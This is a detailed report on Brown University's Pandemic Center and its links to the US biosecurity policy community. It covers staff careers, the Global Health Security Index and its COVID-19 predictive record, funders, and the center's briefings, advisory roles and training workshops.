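# The Brown University Pandemic Center's ties to the US biosecurity policy community

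## The center and the careers of its leaders

The epidemiologist Jennifer Nuzzo directs the Pandemic Center, which opened in October 2022 at Brown University's School of Public Health in Providence, Rhode Island. Its staff study how governments detect and respond to outbreaks, train people for that work, and take their findings to policymakers, partly through an office in Washington, D.C. Several of its senior people came from the federal offices that handle biological threats or from nonprofits that work with those offices.

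The center is small. The Brown Pandemic Center's *Impact Report 2025-2026* lists Nuzzo, three senior advisers, eight faculty members, eight fellows, nine staff and 18 students. Many of the faculty have their main appointments elsewhere in the university, and one is a filmmaker-in-residence. The School of Public Health as a whole has more than 150 faculty and 13 research centers, according to Brown University's *School of Public Health Dean Dr. Ashish K. Jha to depart Brown* (2025).

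Most of the center's work concerns outbreaks, vaccines and preparedness. Its weekly newsletter, the Tracking Report, follows as many as 20 outbreaks at a time and gained more than 12,000 subscribers in its first year. One research project looked for the practices that let health systems in Brazil, Kenya, South Africa and Vietnam spot outbreaks early. Other projects deal with indoor air, diagnostic testing and the financing of preparedness. In November 2026, every press story the center listed on its page *Jennifer Nuzzo, DrPH* was about measles, flu or childhood vaccination.

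Biosecurity is one part of the center's work. The center runs a fellowship for rising biosecurity leaders and campaigns against the creation of "mirror" bacteria, synthetic cells built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognize. It also advises on the oversight of risky research and of AI in biology. In September 2026 it announced a new cohort of fellows who will work on reducing biological threats in Africa (Brown Pandemic Center, *Backed by an Award from the Andrew Carnegie Foundation*, 2026). Nuzzo does not sharply separate biosecurity from ordinary outbreak work. In her letter in the impact report, she calls the US measles outbreak a bellwether of the country's vulnerability to biological attack. On that view, much of the center's ordinary outbreak work is also defense, so the biosecurity share is hard to estimate.

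People in this field use four overlapping terms, and a career in one area need not be a career in another.

- **Biosecurity** means measures to prevent the deliberate misuse, theft or release of dangerous biological agents and of the knowledge to make them. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can quietly buy the parts of a pathogen, is an example.
- **Biosafety** means measures to prevent accidental exposure to such agents or their accidental release, such as the sealed cabinet in which a laboratory worker handles plague bacteria.
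- **Biodefense** is a government's work to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. US strategy includes natural, accidental and deliberate ones. A national stockpile of smallpox vaccine belongs here.
- **Global health security** is the capacity of countries to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks that could cross borders, for instance a health ministry's ability to confirm an Ebola case and trace the patient's contacts before the virus reaches a neighboring country.

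### Founding and the Washington office

The center grew out of conversations in 2021 between Nuzzo and Ashish Jha, a physician who had become dean of the school the year before. Nuzzo told the student newspaper, The Brown Daily Herald, that COVID-19 had given her "deep worries" about how the country would handle later outbreaks, and that Jha wanted to address them at Brown (*School of Public Health launches Pandemic Center*). The center credits the idea to Jha in its *Annual Report 2023*.

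The Brown University School of Public Health announced in November 2021 that Nuzzo would lead a center it was still creating. Its *New Leaders Bring Global, National Expertise to the Brown School* also introduced Scott Rivkees, Florida's former surgeon general and secretary of health, and Claire Wardle, a misinformation specialist. Rivkees joined the center's core faculty. Beth Cameron came to the school from the White House in June 2022.

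When the center opened on 12 October 2022, Jha was on leave and working at the White House. Interim dean Ronald Aubert introduced Nuzzo and Cameron at the ceremony. According to the Brown University School of Public Health, Aubert recalled that the proposal had excited life scientists and also "unusual suspects" from history and classics.

Nuzzo and Cameron were already discussing a Washington office at that launch, and Cameron planned to work from it. The center inaugurated the office, in the National Press Building according to its contact page, on 29 January 2024. Nuzzo told The Brown Daily Herald that they had had the idea from the beginning. She and Jha wanted the center to have connections to policymakers and practitioners so that it would have practical effect and "not just study a problem that had just killed millions of people." In 2022 she had also said that students could learn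 about public policy there. Seth Berkley, another senior adviser, thought Washington was the obvious place to keep pandemics on the agenda in "peacetime," when attention drifts. The founders therefore sought access to policymakers deliberately, though this does not show whether the center's many Washington contacts changed any policy.

### What a career can show

Careers are easy to document, but readers can infer too much from them. A post, grant, joint event or briefing is a link between named parties with a known date. Influence means that an official or legislator did something they would not otherwise have done. Showing it takes different evidence, such as a draft that changed after advice came in or a decision-maker's own account of their reasons.

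Someone who has run a government office knows how decisions get made there, who drafts the documents, and when advice comes too late to matter. They also know people who will take their calls. This knowledge and access are very useful to a university center. But former colleagues often disagree, and serving officials can listen to advice without acting on it.

In its 2023 annual report, the Brown Pandemic Center calls the recruitment of Brown faculty to White House posts "a clear testament to the University's thought leadership" on pandemics. The recruitment shows that the White House wanted those people's skills, but it is weak evidence that ideas developed at Brown shaped what the White House then did.

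### Nuzzo and Cameron

Nuzzo came to Brown from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (the Hopkins center), a research and policy center in Baltimore, where she was a senior scholar. According to her Brown University profile, she also earned her doctorate in epidemiology at Johns Hopkins and taught there as an associate professor. On 2 January 2020, about ten weeks before the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic, she and her colleagues reported on an unknown viral pneumonia in China through the Outbreak Observatory, a project she had founded. She brought her contacts to Brown along with the project, which the Brown center now runs.

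Nuzzo's Brown profile lists only advisory federal roles. She sat on the Environmental Protection Agency's drinking water council and its working group on water security, and in 2025 joined an advisory committee at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). She was also a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, according to the host of its *Global Affairs Expert Webinar Complex Public Health Emergencies* (2025).

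Cameron's career is the center's closest tie to the government's own biosecurity work. A biologist with a doctorate from Johns Hopkins University, she entered government on a fellowship from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which places scientists in federal offices. She worked at the State Department and in the office of Senator Edward Kennedy. Later, in senior jobs at the State Department and the Pentagon, she set up and ran programs to keep biological and chemical materials secure. Outside government she was a vice president at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic weapons risks, and helped design NTI | bio, its program on biological threats. These posts appear in the Brown Pandemic Center's *Elizabeth (Beth) Cameron, Ph.D.*

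Her most senior job was at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates security policy. She twice helped set up and lead its directorate for global health security and biodefense, with the rank of special assistant to the president. According to the 2023 annual report, she did this under Barack Obama and Joe Biden, but her current biography mentions three presidents. She had just left the NSC when Brown hired her, and the Brown University School of Public Health highlighted her White House role in the title of its announcement, *National Security Council and White House Pandemic Preparedness Leader to Join Brown* (2022).

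Cameron advised both the center and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) for at least part of 2024. The center's 2023 annual report describes her as also serving as a senior adviser on global health security at USAID. Despite its title, the report dates from 2024, since it describes the Washington office's opening that January and mentions courses planned for the fall. The Milken Institute's *Beth Cameron* lists both roles as current for the think tank's 27th Global Conference in May 2024. Her present biography lists the USAID role as a past one. Holding both roles at once is a closer link than a former job, because a serving adviser takes part in the agency's work, but it does not show whether any of the center's research entered that work.

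### James and Berkley

The other two senior advisers built their careers mostly outside the US government. Wilmot James was a member of parliament in South Africa and his party's shadow minister of health. He then became a senior research scholar at Columbia University and chaired its Center for Pandemic Research. By April 2023 he was helping to lead a Brown center workshop in Washington. He advises an initiative to reduce biological threats in Africa, which is part of the Global Partnership, a G7-led program against weapons of mass destruction. James works on biosecurity, but his political contacts are mainly African and international.

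James has also consulted for NTI. Cameron helped build NTI's biological program, and Nuzzo develops the Global Health Security Index with NTI colleagues, so three of the center's four most senior people have worked with or for NTI.

Berkley, a Brown-trained physician, joined on 1 September 2023. From 2011 to 2023 he ran Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, which helps lower-income countries immunize children, and he co-founded COVAX, which supplied more than 2 billion COVID-19 vaccine doses to 146 countries. Before that, he founded the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative in 1996 and led it for 15 years. His early career included work with the CDC's Special Pathogens Branch, according to the Brown Pandemic Center's *World-renowned global health expert Dr. Seth Berkley to join Brown University* (2023). Apart from the CDC work, his background in vaccines and global health gives the center little direct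 history with US biodefense, but his knowledge of how to get vaccines to many countries quickly would be useful in planning a response to an engineered pathogen.

### Jha, Lagoudas and the White House fellows

Jha has never directed the center, but it began as his project. He took leave from Brown in April 2022 to coordinate the Biden White House's COVID-19 response and resumed the deanship on 1 July 2023, after 14 months as coordinator, according to Brown University's *After leading federal COVID-19 response, Dr. Ashish Jha to resume role* (2023). He was therefore running the federal response for most of the center's first nine months, but this overlap does not establish that the center, which was still recruiting faculty, contributed to that response.

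Jha left Brown on 31 December 2025. Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs (2026) announced on 5 February 2026 that he had become a senior fellow working on biological risk and pandemic preparedness. He is also co-founder and chief executive of BioRadar, a venture working on early warning of biological threats, according to Network 20/20's *The New Era of Biological Threats and Defense*. The 2023 report lists his successor as dean, Francesca Beaudoin, among the Pandemic Center's faculty affiliates.

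Georgia Lagoudas, a senior fellow at the center, has a record that shows how much a policy staffer can change, and also why the center cannot claim such changes as its own. Like Cameron, she began with an AAAS fellowship. In her CV, Lagoudas (2024) describes three posts:

| Years | Post | Work she describes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | Office of Senator Edward Markey | Led the writing of a bill on engineering biology research that became law within the CHIPS and Science Act |
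| 2020–2021 | State Department | Worked on the Biological Weapons Convention and represented the department in a federal group on DNA synthesis screening |
| 2021–2023 | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Contributed to Biden's executive order on biotechnology and led its implementation |

At the White House she also pressed for cleaner indoor air, and she credits her work with leading to the CDC's first ventilation target, five air changes an hour. By her own account, she helped bring about a statute, an executive order and this federal target, which would all count as influence, but she did so as a government employee before she joined the center. She brought that experience to Brown, where she now leads the center's work on indoor air.

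According to Lagoudas's CV, she was a part-time biosecurity fellow of the Hopkins center from July 2022 to April 2023, while she worked at the White House. During the fellowship, she arranged a White House meeting on biosecurity policy between the fellows and senior officials.

Two more former White House officials hold posts at Brown, though with the school rather than the center. Stephanie Psaki told The Brown Daily Herald that she joined the Department of Health and Human Services in 2021 and then spent two and a half years at the NSC (*From policymaking to academia*, 2025). Psaki (2025) gives her titles there as deputy senior director for global health security and biodefense, from 2023, and US coordinator for global health security, a post to which Biden appointed her in February 2024 as its first holder. This put her in the directorate that Cameron had led, after Cameron left.

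The school's faculty page, *Stephanie Psaki*, lists her as a Distinguished Senior Fellow in Global Health Security. Nikki Romanik, who holds the same title, was deputy director and chief of staff of the White House pandemic office, according to Just Security's *Nikki Romanik*. The school announced both appointments in February 2025. It lists Lagoudas as "Senior Fellow (Pandemic Center)", but Psaki's and Romanik's titles don't mention the center, and the center's 2025–2026 report doesn't include them in its list of fellows. Their experience strengthens Brown's presence in Washington, but counting them as center staff would overstate the center's own ties.

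Cameron, Jha, Lagoudas, Psaki and Romanik all worked in the Biden White House, which gave Brown an unusual concentration of people who knew how one administration ran its biological policy. Their contacts there lost much of their immediate use when the administration left office in January 2025, because their former colleagues no longer held their posts either. Some of the relationships continue in private ventures and at other universities. Romanik co-founded BioRadar with Jha. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biosecurity by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), lists Cameron and Jha among its 15 contributing authors. It was published eight months after Jha left Brown. Joint authorship is better evidence of shared views than a shared employer is, but a list of contributors does not show who supports which recommendation.

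## Joint projects and funders: Johns Hopkins, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and philanthropy

The center's most important joint project, the Global Health Security Index, predates the center. Before the first edition came out in 2019, NTI named three people to lead the work: Cameron, then at NTI; Nuzzo, then at the Hopkins center; and Leo Abruzzese of the Economist Intelligence Unit, the research arm of The Economist's parent company. Cameron and Nuzzo now run much of the Brown center's work, so its partnership with NTI continues a collaboration they began elsewhere.

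### How the index works

The index scores 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to a serious outbreak. NTI and its partners first ran a pilot, in which experts from 12 countries helped build the framework and the team tested it on a few countries. They borrowed from existing technical reviews, such as the World Health Organization's (WHO) evaluations of national preparedness, and added political and social risks.

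For the 2021 edition, researchers answered 171 questions about each country. NTI says there were more than 80 researchers, all working for Economist Impact, which had taken over the Economist group's role. The answers feed into 37 indicators, which are grouped into six categories: prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the risk environment, which includes political stability and public confidence in government. A weighted sum of the categories gives each country a score from 0 to 100.

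The researchers use only public information, so a country gets no credit for an excellent plan it has never published. This gives governments a reason to publish. The rule probably distorts the biosecurity scores more than the others, because governments have good reasons to keep some security arrangements secret.

NTI credits the 2019 and 2021 editions of the index to itself and the Hopkins center, working with Economist Impact. For the current index projects, it lists Brown in place of Hopkins. NTI does not explain the change, but the timing fits Nuzzo's move to Brown. In its 2023 annual report, the Brown Pandemic Center said it was working on the next global edition with money from the Gates Foundation, the Rockefeller Foundation and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). NTI still mentioned a third edition on its website in May 2026. By July it had removed that sentence and described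 a new index for Africa instead. The latest global edition was still the 2021 one, published under the Hopkins center's name.

NTI reports that a leading biochemist who advised New Zealand's government called the 2019 edition of the index key to the country's successful COVID-19 response. This claim comes close to evidence of influence, but it concerns a foreign government and an edition published three years before the Brown center opened.

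### The country that ranked first

The 2019 index ranked the United States first in the world. NTI attributed the ranking to the country's laboratories and scientific staff, its Strategic National Stockpile, and its plans for emergency distribution and communication. The country then did badly against COVID-19. Early studies found that countries with higher scores tended to report more infections and deaths. The title of a 2020 paper by Aitken and colleagues says that the index predicted the burden of COVID-19 "but in the opposite direction." If the scores cannot predict which countries will cope, it is hard to see why donors should use them to decide where to spend money.

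*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) was the center's main reply. Jorge Ledesma was a doctoral student at Brown, and Nuzzo was the senior author. They argued that the early comparisons were flawed because countries with weak health systems miss many of their COVID-19 deaths, which makes them look safer than they were, and because rich countries, which score well, have older populations, who were far more likely to die of the disease.

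To deal with the first problem, the team used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. They took estimates for 2020 and 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research institute that models deaths where records are poor. For the second, they calculated a comparative mortality ratio for each of 183 countries:

ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (*u*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ)

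Here *u*ᵢ is the US death rate from COVID-19 in age group *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the number of people in the country in that age group. The sum is the number of deaths the country would have had if its people had died at US rates for their age. A ratio of 2 means the country had twice that many deaths.

The adjustment changed the correlation between index scores and excess death rates from a weak positive 0.11, which could easily have been chance, to −0.39. With national income held constant, each additional five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.37). The world average ratio was 1.79.

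The United States had the highest score of all, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the study had lower mortality ratios. Ledesma and colleagues point to its risk environment, on which it ranked 30th in that group, and to states acting independently, early rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages from officials. This explanation is sensible, but it supports much of the critics' point that the overall score gave too little warning that a well-equipped country might fail to use what it had.

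The broader finding is also fragile. When the team replaced the IHME figures with excess-death estimates from WHO and The Economist, the link between the index and mortality disappeared, and only the risk environment still predicted fewer deaths. In countries that scored below 40, IHME's estimates were generally two to three times WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the WHO and Economist models rely too heavily on reported deaths, and they cite a survey in Zambia that found ten times the official number of COVID-19 deaths. They may be right, but almost all the estimates for sub-Saharan Africa and much of Asia come from statistical models, so the result depends on which model one trusts.

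Nuzzo had helped lead the index, three of her coauthors worked at NTI, and two worked at the Gates Foundation, which had helped fund the index. They declared no competing interests. To their credit, they used public data that anyone can reanalyze and reported the unfavorable check in their abstract. NTI's announcement, *New Study Shows Robust Pandemic Preparedness Strongly Linked to Lower COVID-19 Mortality*, states that investments made before the pandemic "saved lives," which a correlation between countries cannot establish. The center repeated the main finding in its 2023 annual report without mentioning that it depended on the choice of death estimates.

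The study offers almost no support either way on biosecurity. After adjusting for income, it found no clear link between mortality and a country's scores for biosecurity, biosafety or the oversight of dual-use research of concern. Such research is life-science work done for good ends whose results could be directly misapplied to cause serious harm. The lack of a clear link is expected, because a measure such as locking a pathogen freezer may prevent an outbreak but doesn't help a country that already has one.

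### The Africa Health Security Index

The new index for Africa appeared on 22 July 2026, during an Ebola outbreak in Central Africa. African officials and experts had asked for their own tool after the 2021 global edition, according to NTI's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026). The index covers 54 countries with 190 questions, including new ones on climate and regional cooperation, and does not rank the countries.

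NTI and Brown led the project with Economist Enterprise and the Science for Africa Foundation. Economist Enterprise collected the data between June 2025 and January 2026, and researchers at universities in Tunis and Johannesburg checked them. Four members of the Brown center reviewed and analyzed data, helped with the writing and coordinated the partners, according to NTI's *About the AHS Index* (2026). The Gates Foundation paid for the project.

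The average score rose from 32.4 in 2021 to 41.5, and 52 of the 54 countries gained at least a point. Detection and reporting improved most, by 20 points, while the risk environment got slightly worse. South Africa scored 62.8 and Guinea-Bissau 25.2, according to NTI's *AHS Index 2026 In Brief* (2026). The data may be too early to show the full effect of recent cuts in American and European aid.

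The biosecurity results were much worse than the average. The Brown University Pandemic Center's *Africa's Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared* (2026) gives mean scores of 14.9 for biosecurity, 18.2 for biosafety and 1.9 for oversight of dual-use research. Only eight countries keep track of which facilities hold dangerous pathogens. Countries have been building laboratories faster than writing rules for them. But South Africa raised its biosecurity score from 6 to 54 in five years, and the number of countries with an agency responsible for biosafety rose from one to 12.

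This project is the most relevant to biosecurity of the center's work with NTI, but its connection to US policy is indirect. It is intended for African governments and their donors, and NTI wanted the data to inform commitments at a United Nations meeting on pandemics in September 2026. American officials could use the scores to decide where to spend health security aid, but neither NTI nor the center has named one who has.

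### Munich, February 2025

In February 2025 the center, NTI and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which finances vaccines against epidemic diseases, held a biosecurity event during the Munich Security Conference. Politicians, generals and diplomats attend the conference every year, so it is a good place to raise biological threats with people who do not usually work on health. Young biosecurity specialists from the Global South, including fellows of the center's training program, led the event.

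They produced an opinion piece in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and a declaration that experts from several countries endorsed. According to the Brown Pandemic Center, they argued that global safety depends on strong local leadership and on spreading biosecurity expertise more evenly across the world. The center calls the declaration "historic." It shows that three organizations could agree on a program and bring people together to promote it, but it came from rising leaders and does not bind any government.

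The collaboration with CEPI grew afterwards. At the 2026 conference, Cameron argued for setting targets for how much defense, security and health ministries spend on biosecurity. The center also planned several meetings with CEPI that year, where defense and health agencies would discuss how to get vaccines and treatments to people faster. CEPI helps fund the center and has hosted some of its fellows, so it is not an independent judge of the center's work.

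### What remains of the Hopkins tie

The Brown center doesn't appear to have a formal partnership with the Hopkins center today. Its 2025–2026 impact report lists 11 policy organizations as partners, including NTI | bio, and ten academic institutions and networks, including Harvard, Yale and Texas A&M. The Hopkins center is on neither list. Such lists can leave out informal contacts and papers co-written by individual researchers, but it would be strange to omit a working agreement between two such prominent centers.

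The Brown and Johns Hopkins centers are connected mostly by past work. The global index moved from Hopkins to Brown, and Nuzzo took the Outbreak Observatory to Brown. Diane Meyer, the Brown center's lead research scientist, now directs the observatory, and its current projects don't require Hopkins's involvement. Meyer's team has been interviewing state and local health officials about their response to H5N1 bird flu, and it planned to publish the results with a network of state health leaders that Brown's School of Public Health manages. The team also collects measles data from health departments for the center's newsletter.

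The center's tie to NTI is much stronger. It includes a current joint index, a joint event and a place on the partner list. The center has also mentored Brown undergraduates on placements at NTI.

### The center's money

By the time of its 2023 annual report, the center's faculty had raised or received commitments of nearly $3 million for projects since the fall of 2022. The center names the funders but gives no sums for them:

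- The Gates Foundation, Gates Ventures and the Wellcome Trust paid for research on early warning of outbreaks.
- The CDC Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the CDC, helped start a study of how states and communities had handled COVID-19.
- The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which is mainly concerned with the federal budget, paid for a guide to expanding testing in an emergency.

The Peterson Foundation gave Brown $1 million in 2022 for research on pandemic policy, and the university divided $226,536 of it among four researchers, including Nuzzo, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *University professors awarded total of over 225 thousand in grants* (2023). Nuzzo's share was therefore a small part of the $3 million.

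The amounts of two later grants are public. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness"* lists a March 2025 grant of $450,000 over three years for the center's operations, recommended by Open Philanthropy, which advises the foundation on its grants. A year later Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, gave $900,000 over three years to train African specialists in reducing biological threats. The Brown University Pandemic Center's *Strengthening Biological Threat Reduction in Africa* (2026) describes an annual course and fellowships for three to five people a year. The fellows will work with organizations such as CEPI and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, and their tasks will include helping countries comply with the Biological Weapons Convention.

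The two grants differ in kind as well as size. Carnegie's money is for a particular program, which the center has to deliver. Operating support can pay for whatever keeps a center running, such as rent, administration or a researcher's time between projects, so it gives the director more freedom. It also means the funder helps support everything the center does, including work it did not choose.

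In its 2025–2026 report, the center thanks eight institutional funders: Carnegie, CEPI, Coefficient Giving, the Gates Foundation, Gates Ventures, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, Sentinel Bio and the Wellcome Trust. It again gives no amounts. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund presumably supports the center's work on mirror bacteria. The center doesn't specify what the money from Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity grantmaker, is for. Newsletter readers have also begun to send small gifts, about eight a month.

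No federal agency is on that list, and the center named none as a funder of its own projects in the 2023 report. The center can therefore criticize the government without risking a federal grant. It also lacks one common way to gain influence, which is to do a study that an agency has commissioned and intends to use.

Open Philanthropy's operating grant comes to $150,000 a year, which would probably cover one or two salaries at a center with nine staff. Carnegie's grant is worth twice as much, $300,000 a year. Added to the nearly $3 million, the two grants bring the announced total since the center opened to a little under $4.35 million. Open Philanthropy's grant is about a tenth of that, but its true share must be smaller, because the total leaves out the Gates Foundation's money for the Africa index and everything else that came in after the 2023 report without a public figure.

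These numbers don't show the center's yearly income, because the $3 million includes commitments that may run for several years and some of the money for joint projects may have gone to partners. They also don't show how much Brown itself contributes in salaries and office space. The center's *Annual Reports* page has two impact reports but no budget, so outsiders can't tell whether the center would survive the loss of Coefficient Giving or any other single funder.

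### Funders in common

Coefficient Giving has supported all three organizations, and Brown's center has received by far the smallest known amount. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, the funder gave the Hopkins center a three-year grant, reported in AP's *John Hopkin's Center for Health Security Gets $16 Million Grant*. It later recommended money for the Hopkins center's doctoral program, and it also paid most of the known cost of NTI's first global index. For comparison, the table includes its 2025 support for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which recommends changes to US biodefense policy.

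| Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown center | Operations | $450,000 | $150,000 | Good Ventures |
| Hopkins center | Health security and biological risks | $16 million | $5.3 million | AP |
| Hopkins center | Doctoral program | $3.9 million | $1.3 million | Open Philanthropy |
| NTI | First global index | $3.56 million | Term not given | NTI |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | General support | $4.6 million | $2.3 million | Open Philanthropy |

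The largest Hopkins grant was about 36 times the size of Brown's and covered the same number of years. The grants come from different periods, and the Hopkins center is older, so the gap doesn't measure the funder's current view of each center. Still, this funder has spent heavily in the field, and Brown's center is a minor recipient.

Sentinel Bio has supported both university centers. According to Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant*, it advised a donor to give the Hopkins center $1,076,000 in general support, partly so that the center could inform senior decision-makers in the United States and abroad. The Gates Foundation has funded both Brown and NTI. It gave NTI $250,000 toward the first global index, years before it paid for the African one.

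The same few subjects keep coming up at Brown, Hopkins and NTI. A simple explanation for much of this overlap is that Nuzzo and Cameron were working on these subjects together before the Brown center had any funders. Shared funders may also help explain it, even if they give no instructions. A foundation that cares about engineered pandemics will pick applicants who already share that concern, and applicants learn which projects are likely to win support.

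## Access to Congress and the executive branch, and the training of policy staff

The center can reach the federal government by having its leaders testify at public hearings, brief legislators and officials in private, or sit on advisory committees, and by training people who later take government jobs. Testimony is the easiest of these to check because Congress publishes what witnesses submit. A private briefing usually leaves no record except what the participants choose to disclose.

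### Testimony

Nuzzo, Cameron and Berkley do not appear to have testified to Congress since they joined the center. Hearing records are scattered across many committees, so an appearance could have been missed. But the center mentions briefings and lobbying, and no testimony, in the part of its 2025–2026 impact report about advising policymakers.

Ashish Jha, the dean who helped start the center, testified to the Senate health committee on 9 March 2021, more than a year before the center opened. He said that COVID-19 infections had fallen by nearly 70% since early January and that people still had to wear masks (Jha, 2021, *Written Testimony of Ashish K. Jha*).

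Two people from the center's partner organizations have testified about biosecurity several times between them. One is Gerald Parker, an associate dean at Texas A&M University who directs its program on biosecurity and pandemic policy. On 1 February 2023, he addressed a House hearing on how to investigate where pandemics come from (Parker, *Attribution for Natural and Unnatural Emerging Infectious Diseases of Unknown Origin*, 2023). He was also a witness at a Senate hearing on 11 July 2024 (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-376*, 2024).

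The other is Jaime Yassif, who then ran NTI's biological program. She testified on 18 October 2023 before the House subcommittee on the coronavirus pandemic (Yassif 2023, *Testimony of Jaime M. Yassif at U.S. House Hearing*). Parker testified beside her, and according to NTI, the members wanted to know how well existing biosafety and biosecurity practices worked.

Texas A&M University reported that, at a hearing on renewing the main federal preparedness law, Parker asked for a new White House post, a deputy assistant to the president for biodefense, global health security and pandemic preparedness. Because he made the request in public, anyone can compare it with what the White House later did, which isn't possible for advice that Nuzzo or Cameron gave in a private meeting.

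The center's apparent absence from witness lists is weak evidence about its access, because committees choose their own witnesses, often with party politics in mind. A former White House official may also be more useful to congressional staff in a private conversation than in a five-minute opening statement.

### Briefings and lobbying

The Brown Pandemic Center says that its leaders and faculty "frequently brief" members of Congress and their staff. It doesn't say how often, or name the offices. Two of its examples are more specific:

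- Cameron helped with a report for the Bipartisan Alliance for Global Health Security, a group run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She briefed congressional staff on new recommendations for strengthening US biodefense. She is a member of the alliance and became an adviser to the think tank's global health program in 2025.
- Berkley "lobbied directly" for the release of funds meant to support vaccination, and briefed members of Congress on the evidence for vaccines.

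These accounts come from the center's own report, written partly for its donors, so it had good reason to present the meetings favorably, though there is no particular reason to doubt that they happened. Berkley's lobbying would be the easier of the two to follow up, because he wanted something specific. The center does not identify the fund or say whether the government released the money. If it did, other vaccine advocates had probably asked for the same thing.

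In her letter in the report, Nuzzo lists "behind-the-scenes advice" among the center's methods. Private advice lets a staffer ask a basic question without embarrassment or describe a bill that is not yet public, but it also means outsiders can rarely tell whether the advice made any difference. The center has not pointed to a bill or a spending decision that changed after one of its briefings.

The Washington office makes such meetings easier. *From College Hill to Capitol Hill*, a Brown University fundraising article, places the office two blocks from the White House and mentions Brown staff contributing to forums held by the White House and the CDC.

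### Advisory seats

Nuzzo's most prominent federal appointment ended before she could serve. In January 2025 she received a letter appointing her to the Advisory Committee to the Director of the CDC, according to Inside Medicine's *Another CDC purge underway*. The long selection process involved several nomination letters, a review by CDC officials, a conflict-of-interest check and approval by the Department of Health and Human Services. Her four-year term was due to start on 1 July 2025.

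Nobody at the CDC contacted Nuzzo after the letter arrived. The government then dismissed her without giving a reason, before she completed the paperwork that makes an outside adviser a "special government employee." At least two other new members lost their seats, including Natasha Bagdasarian, Michigan's chief medical executive. Nuzzo complained that the government made the decision before the CDC's new director, Susan Monarez, could take over. Monarez was sworn in on 31 July, according to Scientific American, so the dismissal almost certainly came in July.

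The center's impact report, however, says that Nuzzo served on the committee in 2025 until the Trump administration ended her appointment. Her Brown University profile still lists the appointment, dated July 2025. She was at most a nominal member and had no chance to advise the director through the committee.

The committee has limited power. It does not vote on national policy, and no law requires the CDC to have it. But its meetings are public by default, so Nuzzo's advice would have been on the record, unlike anything she tells a congressional office in private.

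Her dismissal was probably not a judgment on Brown. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had fired all 17 members of the separate committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. His department and its agencies had 273 advisory committees at the start of that year, and many of the scientific ones have since been closed or overhauled, according to Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*. The White House dismissed Monarez herself within a month after she was sworn in.

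Nuzzo has other advisory roles, most of them less closely tied to the US government. The Brown Pandemic Center lists her as a member of a National Academies committee set up for the CDC's preparedness center. She also advises the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

Cameron is on a different committee of the National Academies, private institutions that advise the country on science. The committee is studying how to prepare for new biological threats that someone might design with AI, according to the National Academies' *Strengthening Preparedness Against Novel Biological Threat Agents Enabled Through Artificial Intelligence*. Its 15 members will concentrate on medical countermeasures, meaning the vaccines, drugs and tests used against an outbreak. They will also look for gaps in oversight and recommend ways to prevent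 misuse of AI models. The study's recommendations are for the organizations that fund and develop countermeasures, including federal agencies, but no agency has to follow them.

CEPI, the vaccine coalition that helps fund the Brown center, sponsors the study. Cameron also has a leading role in a contract with CEPI, which the National Academies disclose in her committee biography. She is one of 15 members, and the others include people from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, so CEPI could hardly steer the result through her. The connection would matter more if the committee recommended spending that would benefit CEPI.

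The same biography lists Cameron as an adviser on "bioresilience" to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal weapons laboratory in California. Of her current advisory roles, this is the closest to the government.

### The Game Changers workshops

The center's fourth and slower route into government is through workshops for people considering careers in biosecurity policy. It has held three in Washington since April 2023. Its main partner is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains specialists in AI and biotechnology for policy work. Horizon helps its fellows find one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy.

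| Workshop | Keynote speakers | Co-hosts | Other named supporters | More likely to pursue a biosecurity policy career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Jason Matheny, RAND; Stephanie Guerra, White House science office | Horizon | None | Not reported |
| October 2024 | Paul Friedrichs, White House pandemic office; Michelle Rozo, National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology | Horizon | Sentinel Bio, Helena, Policy Entrepreneurs Network | 76% |
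| October 2025 | Gerald Parker, Texas A&M | Horizon; Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M | None | 81% |

The first workshop took place when the center was six months old. Several dozen people from medicine, law, business and universities spent three days learning what a biosecurity policymaker does. They watched a simulated crisis and then worked on policy problems, such as how to weigh the benefits of DNA synthesis against its dangers. The organizers also offered career advice and access to professional coaching and fellowship databases, according to the Brown University Pandemic Center's *The Pandemic Center and the Horizon Institute for Public Service co-host workshop* (2023).

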